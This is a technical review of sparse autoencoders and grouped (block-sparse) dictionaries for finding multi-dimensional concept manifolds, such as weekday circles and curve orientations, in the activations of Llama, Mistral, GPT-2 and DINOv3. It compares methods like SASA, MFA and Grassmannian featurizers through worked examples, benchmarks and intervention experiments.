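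In tests on artificial manifolds, TopK SAEs came closest to capture with about four active latents. They shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more. The covering bound disappears once enough atoms are active to form a basis, but these results show that training does not necessarily produce one. TopK doesn't penalize redundant atoms up to its limit, so a high limit allows dilution.

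The researchers tested five types of SAE, including L1 and TopK, on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Single latents covered local regions, such as one day of the week.

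Spreading a feature over many latents counts as splitting it only if the feature is irreducible, and measuring explained variance cannot establish that. Among the latents for years, many responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. If digit and decade vary independently, the year would count as two features under the separability test, and it would be correct for the SAE to represent them separately.

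### Reading the latents together

An SAE can split a feature among several latents without losing it. If the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, its latents must together preserve the shape of every manifold, whichever atoms it uses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that the atoms of just three well-chosen latents span a subspace in which the arrangement of days or colours is visible. Individual latents differed between SAEs, but the SAEs' codes matched closely when the comparison included only activations from one manifold.

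The best evidence for reading latents together comes from an intervention by Engels and colleagues on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They found the weekday plane from a cluster of SAE atoms, moved activations around the circle in that plane, and measured how far the model's score for the original answer fell relative to its score for the new one. The gap averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to activations from the weekday questions. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of −2.32, but the fitted plane had no effect. The split latents therefore contained a version of the circle that the model uses.

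Dalili and Mahdavi tested how well a few latents distinguish members of a family of concepts, such as days, months or countries, in GPT-2. They chose latents that detect the whole family, then used them to predict which member the text mentioned. The best ordinary SAE reached 68.9% with up to six latents and 86.7% with up to 24. These scores probably understate how much information the full set of latents contains, because the selection rule required each latent to be active on at least half of a family's examples. This rule would exclude a latent that is active only for Monday, although seven such latents, one for each day, would identify every day perfectly.

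However, reading or changing latents one at a time can be misleading. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle and each has its own atom. If a researcher adds the Monday atom to an activation for Wednesday at equal strength, the sum points towards Tuesday. Since Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle, it might well continue as if the text had mentioned Tuesday. The researcher could not predict this from the Monday and Wednesday latents without knowing where the two days lie on the circle.

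A researcher must therefore find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues relied on similar directions, but two atoms on opposite sides of a circle are not similar, and neither are the axes of a basis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead fits an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the pattern of active and inactive latents. With $s_i = 1$ for an active latent and $-1$ for an inactive one,

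$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and the couplings $J_{ij}$ describe the direct relation between two latents, given all the others. A strong coupling of either sign can indicate a shared feature, because latents that form a basis tend to be active together and have positive couplings, while latents that shatter a manifold exclude one another and have negative couplings.

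On one SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and found another related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. In a comparison limited to three concepts with three latents each, the couplings and a simpler measure of shared activity grouped latents best, while similarity of direction failed. The researchers call such grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings, and the way the SAE divided the manifold limits how good the groups can be.

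## How is a group-sparse dictionary fitted to network activations?

The latents in a group-sparse dictionary are divided into groups before training, as in independent subspace analysis (ISA), and training finds a subspace for each group. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher has to work out after training which latents belong together. The group-sparse design follows from an assumption about how activations arise.

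### Activations as sums of points

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proposes that an activation $x$ is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of feature $i$, and $S$ is the small set of features present in the input. The paper calls this model the additive mixture of manifolds. If a text mentions a Tuesday in March, its activation would contain one point from the circle of weekdays and one from the circle of months, added to the points from its other features.

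Group sparsity suits this model, because it limits how many manifolds contribute but not where on each manifold the point lies.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, adopt this model as a hypothesis and add that each manifold lies in a linear subspace of $b$ dimensions, far fewer than the activation has. This restricts which manifolds are allowed, because even a curve, where one number specifies a position, can span many dimensions. A circle spans two and a helix three, and a more tangled curve could span hundreds. They expect features in trained networks to span few dimensions, because the subspaces of features that occur together must fit side by side in the activation space or interfere with one another.

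Let the columns of $D_g$ be perpendicular atoms of unit length that span the subspace of feature $g$, and let $z_g$ be the vector of their coefficients. With a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the model becomes a sum over groups:

$$x = \sum_g D_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

### From switching groups on and off to a penalty

Fel and colleagues derive the group penalty from a spike-and-slab prior. Each group is on with probability $q$, in which case its coefficient vector $z_g$ is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R$. Otherwise, all its coefficients are exactly zero. The name refers to the spike of probability at zero and the flat slab around it.

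If $V$ is the volume of the ball, a group that is off adds $\log(1-q)$ to the log prior, and a group that is on adds $\log q - \log V$. Switching a group on therefore lowers the log prior by $\log\big((1-q)V/q\big)$, wherever in the ball its coefficients lie. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds the squared error divided by $-2\sigma^2$. After a change of sign and multiplication by $\sigma^2$, the most probable coefficients are those that minimize

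$$\frac{1}{2}\Big|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active groups}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-q)\,V}{q}.$$

For example, suppose each group is on 1% of the time, the noise has variance 1 and $R$ is 10. Then $\lambda$ is 7.6 for groups of one dimension, 10.3 for groups of two and 15.4 for groups of four. A larger group therefore has to remove more error to justify switching it on.

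These values depend on the units of the coefficients, so the derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size. The formula compares the probability of being exactly zero with a density over the other values, and a density changes with the units. Measuring the same coefficients in units ten times as large would reduce the penalty for a two-dimensional group from 10.3 to 5.7 on the original scale.

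Other slabs give related penalties. A Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared length of each active group. Fel and colleagues also note that a density that falls exponentially with the group norm, as assumed in ISA, gives a penalty on the sum of group norms.

All these penalties depend on a group only through its norm, because the axes within a group can rotate freely, as in ISA. If $Q$ is such a rotation, then

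$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^T)(Q z_g),$$

so a penalty that distinguished $z_g$ from $Q z_g$ would charge the feature for an arbitrary choice of axes. Since a rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length, the penalty can depend only on the length.

The argument does not account for the shape of the manifold. A prior could favour points near a particular helix and rotate along with the axes. The flat slab makes every point in the ball equally likely, including points far from the helix. Fitting the model therefore means looking for the subspace that contains a manifold, and the manifold appears only afterwards, in the coefficients of real inputs.

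### One pass from encoder to decoder

Finding the exact minimum would require comparing sets of active groups. If 8 of a dictionary's 4,096 groups are active, there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ possible sets, and no efficient method solves the problem in general. Methods for network activations use a single pass instead of a search.

A linear encoder first computes a vector $p_g = E_g x + c_g$ for each group, where $E_g$ is a matrix of weights and $c_g$ an offset. The algorithm then takes the norm $|p_g|$ of every group and selects groups in one of two ways. It can keep the $k$ groups with the largest norms and set the others to zero. Alternatively, it can shrink every group by a threshold $\theta$:

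$$z_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{|p_g|},\, 0\Big)\, p_g.$$

Group soft-thresholding sets groups with a norm below $\theta$ to zero and reduces the norm of the rest by $\theta$, as in the moving-edge example. A linear decoder then adds up the groups' contributions, $\hat x = \sum_g D_g z_g$. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error $|x - \hat x|^2$ over many activations.

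The table shows the calculation for one activation, using three groups of two atoms. To keep the arithmetic simple, the six atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder output equals the true coefficients.

| Group | Encoder output | Norm | Keep the two largest | Shrink by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2.0, 2.0) | 2.83 | (−2.0, 2.0) | (−1.29, 1.29) |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.0) | 2.50 | (2.5, 0.0) | (1.5, 0.0) |
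| 3 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | (0.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 0.0) |

Group 1 has the largest norm, although group 2 has the largest single coefficient. Keeping two groups leaves a squared error of 0.25, all from group 3. Shrinkage leaves an error of 2.25 because it also reduces the norms of the two active groups by 1 each. A trained encoder can offset some of this shrinkage by producing larger outputs.

A code that kept the four largest coefficients, regardless of group, would leave an error of 0.09, because its fourth coefficient would be the −0.4 in group 3 instead of the zero in group 2. Such a code can choose any four atoms, so it always fits at least as well as a grouped code with the same atoms and the same number of active coefficients. The reason for using groups must therefore be something other than lower reconstruction error.

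A group that never ranks among the $k$ largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from the squared error. Fel and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss that trains the next $k$ groups in the ranking to reconstruct what the selected groups missed.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

A featurizer is any method that breaks activations into features. Fel and colleagues call their three grouped versions block-sparse featurizers. All three allow positive and negative coefficients and use a linear decoder, but they place their constraints in different parts of the model.

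| Featurizer | Encoder | Constraint on atoms | Selection | Active groups per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Free | Limit on the total size of each group's atoms | Largest norms | Exactly $k$ |
| Grassmannian | Decoder transposed, times one learned scale | Perpendicular and of unit length within a group | Largest norms | Exactly $k$ |
| Group lasso | Free | No orthogonality required | Shrinkage, with a learned threshold per group | Varies |

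The vanilla version constrains the code. With one atom per group, it is a TopK SAE whose latents can be negative. The limit on atom size prevents the model from dividing a group's coefficients by ten and multiplying its atoms by ten, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but lower the group in the ranking. It does not prevent the opposite rescaling, in which small atoms have large coefficients.

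With free atoms, the group norm is also an uneven measure of strength. Contributions of equal length can have different group norms, as with a pair of image atoms that are not in quadrature, and the selection then ranks one above the other.

The Grassmannian version removes this problem by requiring the atoms within each group to be perpendicular and of unit length. (A Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension.) The encoder computes $z_g = \gamma D_g^T x$, where $\gamma$ is a single learned scale shared by all the groups. Because of the constraint, the norm of $z_g$ equals the length of the group's contribution. It also equals $\gamma$ times the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace, and this projection length is the quantity that Kohonen's network and ISA use. Training makes the atoms drift slightly out of perpendicular, so the algorithm makes them perpendicular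 again every 20 steps.

If two features are present and their subspaces overlap, the projection onto the first subspace also picks up part of the second feature. An untied encoder can learn weights that cancel some of this interference, but an encoder tied to the decoder has to use the decoder's atoms.

The group lasso version adds a penalty on the sum of group norms, $\lambda \sum_g |z_g|$, which statisticians call the group lasso, to the squared error. It uses shrinkage, so an activation with many features can have more active groups than one with few. Fel and colleagues found the number of active groups hard to control through $\lambda$ alone, so they apply the penalty only while that number exceeds a target. They describe this as a practical device. As a result, the trained model doesn't minimize one fixed objective of the kind the prior suggests.

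### Why a rectifier cuts the subspace down to a cone

Most SAEs pass the encoder output through a rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero. A group with perpendicular atoms can then represent only a quarter of the plane if it has two atoms, or a sixteenth of its subspace if it has four. This region is a cone, since scaling a point up or down keeps it inside. With two atoms, it would contain only three or four of twelve months spaced evenly in a ring around the origin.

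In the worked example, a rectifier would also turn group 1 from (−2.0, 2.0) into (0.0, 2.0), moving its angle from 135 to 90 degrees and lowering its norm to 2.0. Group 2 would then rank first. Fel and colleagues avoid both errors by leaving the rectifier out.

This reasoning is strongest for features whose values surround the origin, such as a ring centred on zero. The calendar features in GPT-2 are closer to cones, and three atoms placed around such a shape could reproduce all of it with positive coefficients. A group with a rectifier can therefore be large enough, but only for features that stay on one side of the origin.

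### A penalty on unused dimensions

The three featurizers have groups of one size, although features may differ in dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi address this with subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA). The encoder, the selection of the largest norms and the decoder are nearly those of the vanilla featurizer, but the objective has an extra term:

$$\text{average of } |x - \hat x|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*.$$

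The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the contribution of group $g$. Its singular values measure how strongly it scales the activation along each of several perpendicular directions, and the group doesn't use directions whose singular value is zero. The nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of these values. Penalizing this norm shrinks all the singular values and sets the small ones to zero, as an L1 penalty does to coefficients, so the group uses fewer dimensions.

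For a group that doesn't interfere with others, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $v$ be the mean square of the activation along one direction, counting zero for inputs on which the group is inactive. Passing on that direction with strength $s$ leaves an error of $v(1-s)^2$ and costs $\lambda s$. The best strength is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v},$$

or zero if $v$ is at most $\lambda/2$. A six-dimensional group that receives a circle would thus keep two directions and drop the four in which little varies.

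The same formula disadvantages rare features, because $v$ also depends on how often the group is active. Suppose $\lambda = 0.002$ and a direction has a mean square of 1 whenever its group is active. If the group is active on 10% of inputs, $s$ is 0.99, but if it is active on only 0.1%, $s$ is zero and the direction disappears. A penalty strong enough to remove the spare dimensions of common features could therefore remove rare features altogether.

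Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under ideal conditions, minimizing the objective puts a feature in one group. The theorem assumes that every input contains the same single feature and no noise, and that the feature's values are spread evenly over a full sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ at least two. It also assumes that exactly one group is active per input, that each group has at least $d$ dimensions, and that $\lambda$ is positive but below $t^2/d$. Under these assumptions, every solution with the lowest possible loss uses the same group for almost all inputs, and that group's contributions span exactly the feature's subspace.

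To see where the result comes from, take a circle whose two coordinates each have a mean square of 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. If a single group handles the whole circle, the total loss is 0.38. If one group handles the left and right quarters and another handles the top and bottom quarters, the loss is at least 0.67, because each half still varies along both directions and each group is penalized for passing on both. Without the rank penalty, both arrangements would reach a loss of zero. Selecting whole groups is therefore not enough to stop a feature from splitting across groups, and in this setting the rank penalty prevents it.

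Real activations contain many features at once, and the theorem doesn't show that the encoder would select the right groups in that case. Dalili and Mahdavi cite an older guarantee for a slower search that adds one group at a time. If the dictionary is known and there is no noise, this search succeeds when fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ groups are active, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions from different groups.

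Even that guarantee doesn't cover SASA's main dictionary for GPT-2, which has 4,096 groups of six atoms in 768 dimensions. If every group spans six dimensions, $\mu$ must be at least 0.035 however evenly the groups are arranged. The guarantee then allows at most 14 active groups, but SASA uses 20. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still work well in practice, though the evidence for that has to be experimental.

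### Nonlinear experts and mixtures of regions

Two other designs from 2026 give each feature several dimensions. Fel and colleagues describe Francel's SMixAE as a set of small networks called experts. A linear layer with an offset feeds a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Each expert then compresses its share of the output to a few coordinates. The largest norms of these coordinates across a whole batch of inputs determine which experts are active for each input, so some inputs can have more active experts than others.

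An expert's coordinates can have either sign because the compression comes after the rectifier. But the rectifier distorts the feature nonlinearly before the expert computes those coordinates. Undoing the distortion takes extra units, such as a pair with opposite weights, where subtracting one output from the other restores a linear response. Fel and colleagues show that removing the rectifier and selecting separately for each input brings SMixAE close to their vanilla featurizer.

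Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a different account of the data. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that covers the activation space with overlapping Gaussian regions. To generate an activation, the model picks one region $c$ at random and computes

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_c$ are the directions in which it mainly varies, and $z$ is a vector of Gaussian coordinates. The noise $\varepsilon$ has its own variance in each dimension of the activation. Fitting the model means maximizing the probability of the observed activations, with no sparsity penalty. Shafran and colleagues start from clusters of activations and use up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each.

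For a new activation, the model computes the probability $r_c$ that each region $c$ produced it and the most likely coordinates $\hat z_c$ within that region. The reconstruction is the weighted average $\sum_c r_c(\mu_c + W_c \hat z_c)$, where the $r_c$ sum to 1.

The weights in such a formula represent uncertainty about which single region is responsible for the activation, even though the formula resembles a sum of features. Suppose two features contribute the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are present, so the activation is (1, 1). If each feature has its own region, the closest weighted average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5). A group-sparse dictionary reproduces the activation exactly by activating both groups at full strength.

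A mixture can represent a combination of features only if one of its regions covers that combination. If any four of 128 features can occur together, there are 10,668,000 combinations, so a separate region for each would be impractical. A model that sums the contributions of groups needs only 128 groups, one per feature. Fel and colleagues point out that MFA's learned directions can still be used by adding the contributions of several regions instead of averaging them, although the result is no longer the model that was fitted.

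MFA has an advantage when a feature doesn't surround the origin. Its regions have centres, so a ring far from zero needs one centre and two directions. A group's subspace always passes through zero, so the same ring would need a group of three directions. Picking one region is also the right description if activations fall into separate clusters, one for each kind of context. The choice between MFA and a group-sparse dictionary therefore depends on whether a network's features combine freely, which neither derivation can establish.

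### Reading presence and position

A researcher reads the group norm to see whether a feature is present. For image networks, Fel and colleagues display the norm as a heat map showing where in a picture the group is active.

The individual coefficients must be interpreted with more care, because the axes within a group are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues collect the contributions $D_g z_g$ for all the inputs on which a group is active and apply principal component analysis. The resulting axes depend on the data rather than on the particular atoms that training produced, and are ordered by how much the contributions vary along them. The researchers display each patch's position within the feature by mapping its first three coordinates to red, green and blue, so that patches with similar colours lie close together in the feature.

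Principal components don't always determine a unique set of axes. Points spread evenly around a ring vary equally in every direction of its plane, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane are equally good. This leaves the starting point of the angle arbitrary, as in complex-valued sparse coding. A single component also may not correspond to one property of the feature. On a ring of months, neither axis alone represents the month, because the month is given by a point's angle around the ring, which depends on both coordinates.

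A researcher needs labelled inputs to name the positions within a group. If group 1 in the worked example represented the months, its norm of 2.83 would show that a month is present, but its angle of 135 degrees would not by itself show which one. If the researcher then ran known months through the network and found January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further on, 135 degrees would fall halfway between May and June. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace doesn't come with interpretable coordinates, and that their own interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

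## Do grouped dictionaries describe networks better than single directions?

An ungrouped code can always fit at least as well as a grouped one with the same atoms and the same number of active coefficients, so grouped dictionaries need some other advantage. Researchers have tested whether groups recover features planted in artificial data, whether they give shorter descriptions of activations, and whether one group can represent a whole concept in a trained network.

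### Recovering planted features

Fel and colleagues built artificial data from known features, some single directions and others circles, spheres and other curved shapes. Each data point is the sum of points from a few features. After training, they matched each feature with the unit (one group or, in an SAE, one latent) whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. They then measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution this unit reproduced.

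| Method | Variance recovered | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE (small expert networks) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA (mixture of Gaussian regions) | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The highest attainable score was 0.99. The repairs to SMixAE and MFA, described in the previous section, bring both closer to a group-sparse dictionary.

The test favours groups in two ways. The data follow the model from which Fel and colleagues derived their featurizers, and the score rewards units with several dimensions. A single direction can reproduce at most half the variance of a ring centred on zero, and at most a third of the variance of a sphere. An SAE would therefore score lower than a grouped dictionary even if its latents together reproduced every feature perfectly.

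Dalili and Mahdavi avoided the second problem by measuring reconstruction within each feature's subspace, regardless of which units contributed to it. They used the same data as the splitting experiment described earlier, in which each input is a sum of four features. Both dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, and their subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA) always had four active groups.

| Active coefficients | Model | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
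|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | TopK SAE | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| 64 | SASA, groups of 16 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| 32 | TopK SAE | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| 32 | SASA, groups of 8 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With 64 active coefficients, SASA does better than the SAE on every feature of four or more dimensions. An ungrouped code with ideal coefficients should do at least as well as a grouped one, so the SAE probably falls short because of its training or its one-pass encoder. With 32 active coefficients, SASA does much better on 16-dimensional features but worse on those with 1, 4 or 12 dimensions. A 12-dimensional feature is too large for one group of eight, so it needs two of the four permitted groups. The advantage of grouping therefore depends on how well the group size fits the features.

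Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) includes this option in a test of the Grassmannian featurizer, the version with perpendicular atoms and a tied encoder. The researchers planted 128 features, half straight and half curved, and summed four at a time. The featurizer had 256 groups of three atoms, and the SAE had the same number of parameters.

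| Method | Independent features | Features that tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Grassmannian featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping afterwards closes more than half the gap when the features are independent. It works less well when the features tend to occur together, because it relies on statistics of joint activity and can wrongly merge two associated features into one. The featurizer's score did not change.

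Its 0.77 is well below the 0.93 or more that Fel and colleagues report. The data may have been harder, since the planted features use between 192 and 256 directions in total, in a space of only 128 dimensions. Their subspaces must overlap, so each group picks up part of other features. Some features also split between groups, even in this favourable setting.

### Counting bits

Nobody knows the true features of real activations. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries, with groups of 1 to 32 atoms, on activations from DINOv3, a vision network that computes one activation for each patch of an image. Reconstruction improved with the number of groups, the number of active groups and the size of the groups. But if the number of active groups stays the same, larger groups provide more coefficients, so they reconstruct better whatever the features are like.

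They answer it by counting all the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, a measure called description length. To choose the accuracy, they coarsened DINOv3's activations and passed them to readouts trained for three tasks. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly suffered until the coarsened activations explained less than about 80% of the original variance. Estimating depth needed about 90%. For a dictionary of $G$ groups with $k$ active, the description length of an activation $x$ is

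$$L(x) = \log_2 \binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term, the support cost, is for specifying which groups are active. The others are for the coefficients $z$, the residual $r$ left after reconstruction, and the dictionary $D$. The dictionary term is divided by $N$, the number of activations the dictionary describes.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 groups of three atoms and 10 groups are active. Specifying the active groups takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{10}$, or about 78 bits, and selects 30 atoms. Specifying 30 of 3,000 atoms individually takes $\log_2\binom{3000}{30}$, or about 239 bits. Grouping saves about 161 bits per activation but rules out most combinations of atoms.

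The saving is useful only if the atoms in a group are needed together. If the activation contained ten one-dimensional features, an SAE could specify ten of the 3,000 atoms in about 94 bits and send ten coefficients. The grouped code would save 16 bits by specifying groups instead of atoms, but it would send 20 extra coefficients, which would normally take more than 16 bits.

On DINOv3, groups of several atoms gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every number of groups and active groups tested. The best group size was between two and four atoms and fell somewhat as the number of groups grew. All three featurizers gave similar results at both levels of accuracy.

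In these comparisons, specifying which groups are active takes the same number of bits for every group size, because the number of groups and the number of active groups stay fixed. The gain must come from a smaller residual, which saves more bits than the extra coefficients and atoms require. This answers the objection about reconstruction well, because the total includes the bits needed for the larger groups' additional capacity. Compared with an SAE that has equally many atoms and active coefficients, a grouped dictionary would need fewer bits to specify which atoms are active, but the SAE would tend to leave a smaller residual.

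Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the groups use, using the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a group's coefficients divided by the part that lies along its strongest direction. It averaged about three even when groups had 16 atoms. The other 13 dimensions may still have been in use, because each weak direction adds little to the stable rank. For example, the stable rank is about 3 both for a group with three equally strong directions and for a group with one direction of squared size 1 and fifteen of squared size 0.13.

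In other tests on DINOv3, the best single group detected an ImageNet class more accurately than the best single latent. Maps of where groups were active were also smoother than those for single directions, about five times smoother for groups of four atoms with 64 groups active.

Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun. The norm of one group followed the amount of light on the object at every height of the sun, another group tracked cast shadows, and both responded to all twelve objects. Because a norm is a single number, this result shows that a group can follow a physical quantity but doesn't show that representing the quantity takes several dimensions.

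### One group for every curve orientation

The clearest example of a circle in a vision network comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues had found neurons in it that detect curves, each at a narrow range of orientations. Gorton later used an SAE to find latents for most of the orientations that the neurons missed. Together, the latents cover the full circle, though each covers only a small part of it.

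Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with groups of 16 atoms and found one group that responds to curves at every orientation. They showed the network synthetic curves at each angle $\theta$ and wrote the group's contribution, after subtracting its average, as a sum of harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right).$$

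Each pair of vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ spans a plane, in which the contribution circles the origin $\omega$ times as the curve makes one full turn. The first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second accounts for 18% and does not change when the curve is turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this second harmonic to explain an older observation that some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees.

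Enough harmonics can describe any closed path, so the paper compares these shares with a null baseline and reports that they are far from random. This is evidence that the contributions depend on orientation in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the three harmonics as separate codes, because any contribution that changes smoothly with orientation will have most of its variance in the lowest harmonics.

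The group also illustrates the problem with the stable rank. If each harmonic splits its variance evenly between the two axes of its plane, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total variance and the stable rank is about 3.4, yet the first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions.

### Absorption in language models

Single latents in language models often fail to activate on some of the inputs they appear to describe. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S, and another responds to the word "short". Training can reduce the number of active latents by making the "short" latent represent the first letter as well. In this failure, called absorption, the S latent stays inactive on "short", so anyone reading it would conclude that the word does not begin with S.

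Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in GPT-2 with a standard first-letter test, which they extended to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. Mean absorption estimates how much of the evidence for a letter or family comes from units other than its main ones. Full absorption is the share of cases where all the main units are inactive and another unit takes over.

They compared SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary, which had 20 active groups of six atoms, to SAEs with the same number of atoms and a target of 120 active latents. The SAEs were of three types: TopK, which limits the number of active latents for each input; BatchTopK, which sets the limit over a batch of inputs; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

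| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Family absorption, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Family absorption, full | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next word when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 100% for the original activation and 0% for an activation of all zeros. SASA scores one point lower than the best SAE, but it loses about four times as much of the performance (1.3% versus 0.3%).

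In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a unit from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the unit will be active. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group holding several related values is harder to capture in one description. This is plausible, and it would be a drawback for anyone who wants a list of labelled features.

SASA had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine tested combinations of three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, but the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four. At every dictionary size, at least one type of SAE had lower mean first-letter absorption than SASA when 60 coefficients were active.

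The scoring also helps SASA. The family test scores each group of six atoms as one unit for SASA, but each single latent as one unit for an SAE, and a larger unit has more ways to respond to a family. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six atoms to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE. Mean first-letter absorption, which they scored by individual coefficients for both methods, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

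Even that test's measure of full absorption is asymmetric, because it requires the main coefficients to be almost exactly zero, while every coefficient in an active group is usually nonzero, however little it contributes.

Member prediction tests most directly whether a unit shows both that a concept is present and which version it is. SASA used the six coefficients of one group, while an SAE could use up to six latents. With a budget of 24 atoms, SASA's accuracy rose to 94.8%, still above the best SAE's 86.7%. As noted earlier, though, the rule for choosing latents puts the SAEs at a disadvantage.

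Group size also affected reconstruction in GPT-2, but in the opposite direction from the DINOv3 experiment. In smaller dictionaries with 120 active coefficients, the reconstruction score fell from 99.0% for groups of two to 98.4% for groups of eight. Larger groups reconstruct better when the number of active groups is fixed, but slightly worse when the number of active coefficients is fixed. A reconstruction score for a grouped dictionary is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which number was fixed.

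### Changing a model's predictions through a group

A group could correlate with a concept without containing the information that the network uses. To test whether the network uses a group's information, Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using prompts that repeat a sentence and stop before the month or weekday, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They removed the component in one group's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at the earlier name, then added up the next-word probabilities of all month names or all weekday names.

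| Removed from the activation | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subspace of the group that best detects the names | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Subspace of the next-best group for the same names | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Subspace of the group for the other kind of name | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| A random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also had almost no effect, so the size of the change does not explain the drop. Removing the next-best group is the most informative control, because if the months were split evenly between two groups, removing either should have had a similar effect. About half the probability remained, either because other parts of the activation also identify the name or because the rest of the sentence already makes a weekday likely.

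They also replaced the earlier name with an unrelated noun and added a vector from the selected group. At twice its normal strength, the vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. With control vectors of the same length, these probabilities reached at most 11.3%.

These interventions support the claim that the groups contain information the model uses, but they do not compare groups with SAE latents. The added vector is an average over many names, so it is a single direction, which a single latent could also supply. The measure adds up all twelve months or all seven days, so it cannot show whether the group determines which month or day the model predicts.

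### Features that split and features that merge

Jerpelea and Ananthram found that grouping often fails to keep each feature in one group, as it was meant to. They trained ten featurizers on the same artificial data with different random starts. Straight lines, spheres, helices and tori each nearly always ended up in one group, but other shapes split across groups in some runs and not in others. Every feature ended up in a single group in at least one run, so groups of three atoms were large enough and the splits were due to training.

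Features still split across groups whether there were 128, 256 or 512 groups for 128 features. Allowing more active groups made the splitting worse, and with eight groups active for every four features present, no feature stayed in one group. This is a serious problem for real networks, where nobody knows how many features an activation contains.

Two groups that share a feature usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, unlike SAE latents that each cover a stretch of a curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of groups through training. Both groups began to respond to the feature at about the same time. Their subspaces overlapped somewhat at first, then moved apart. Once each group covers variation that the other misses, removing either would raise the error. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why the split starts.

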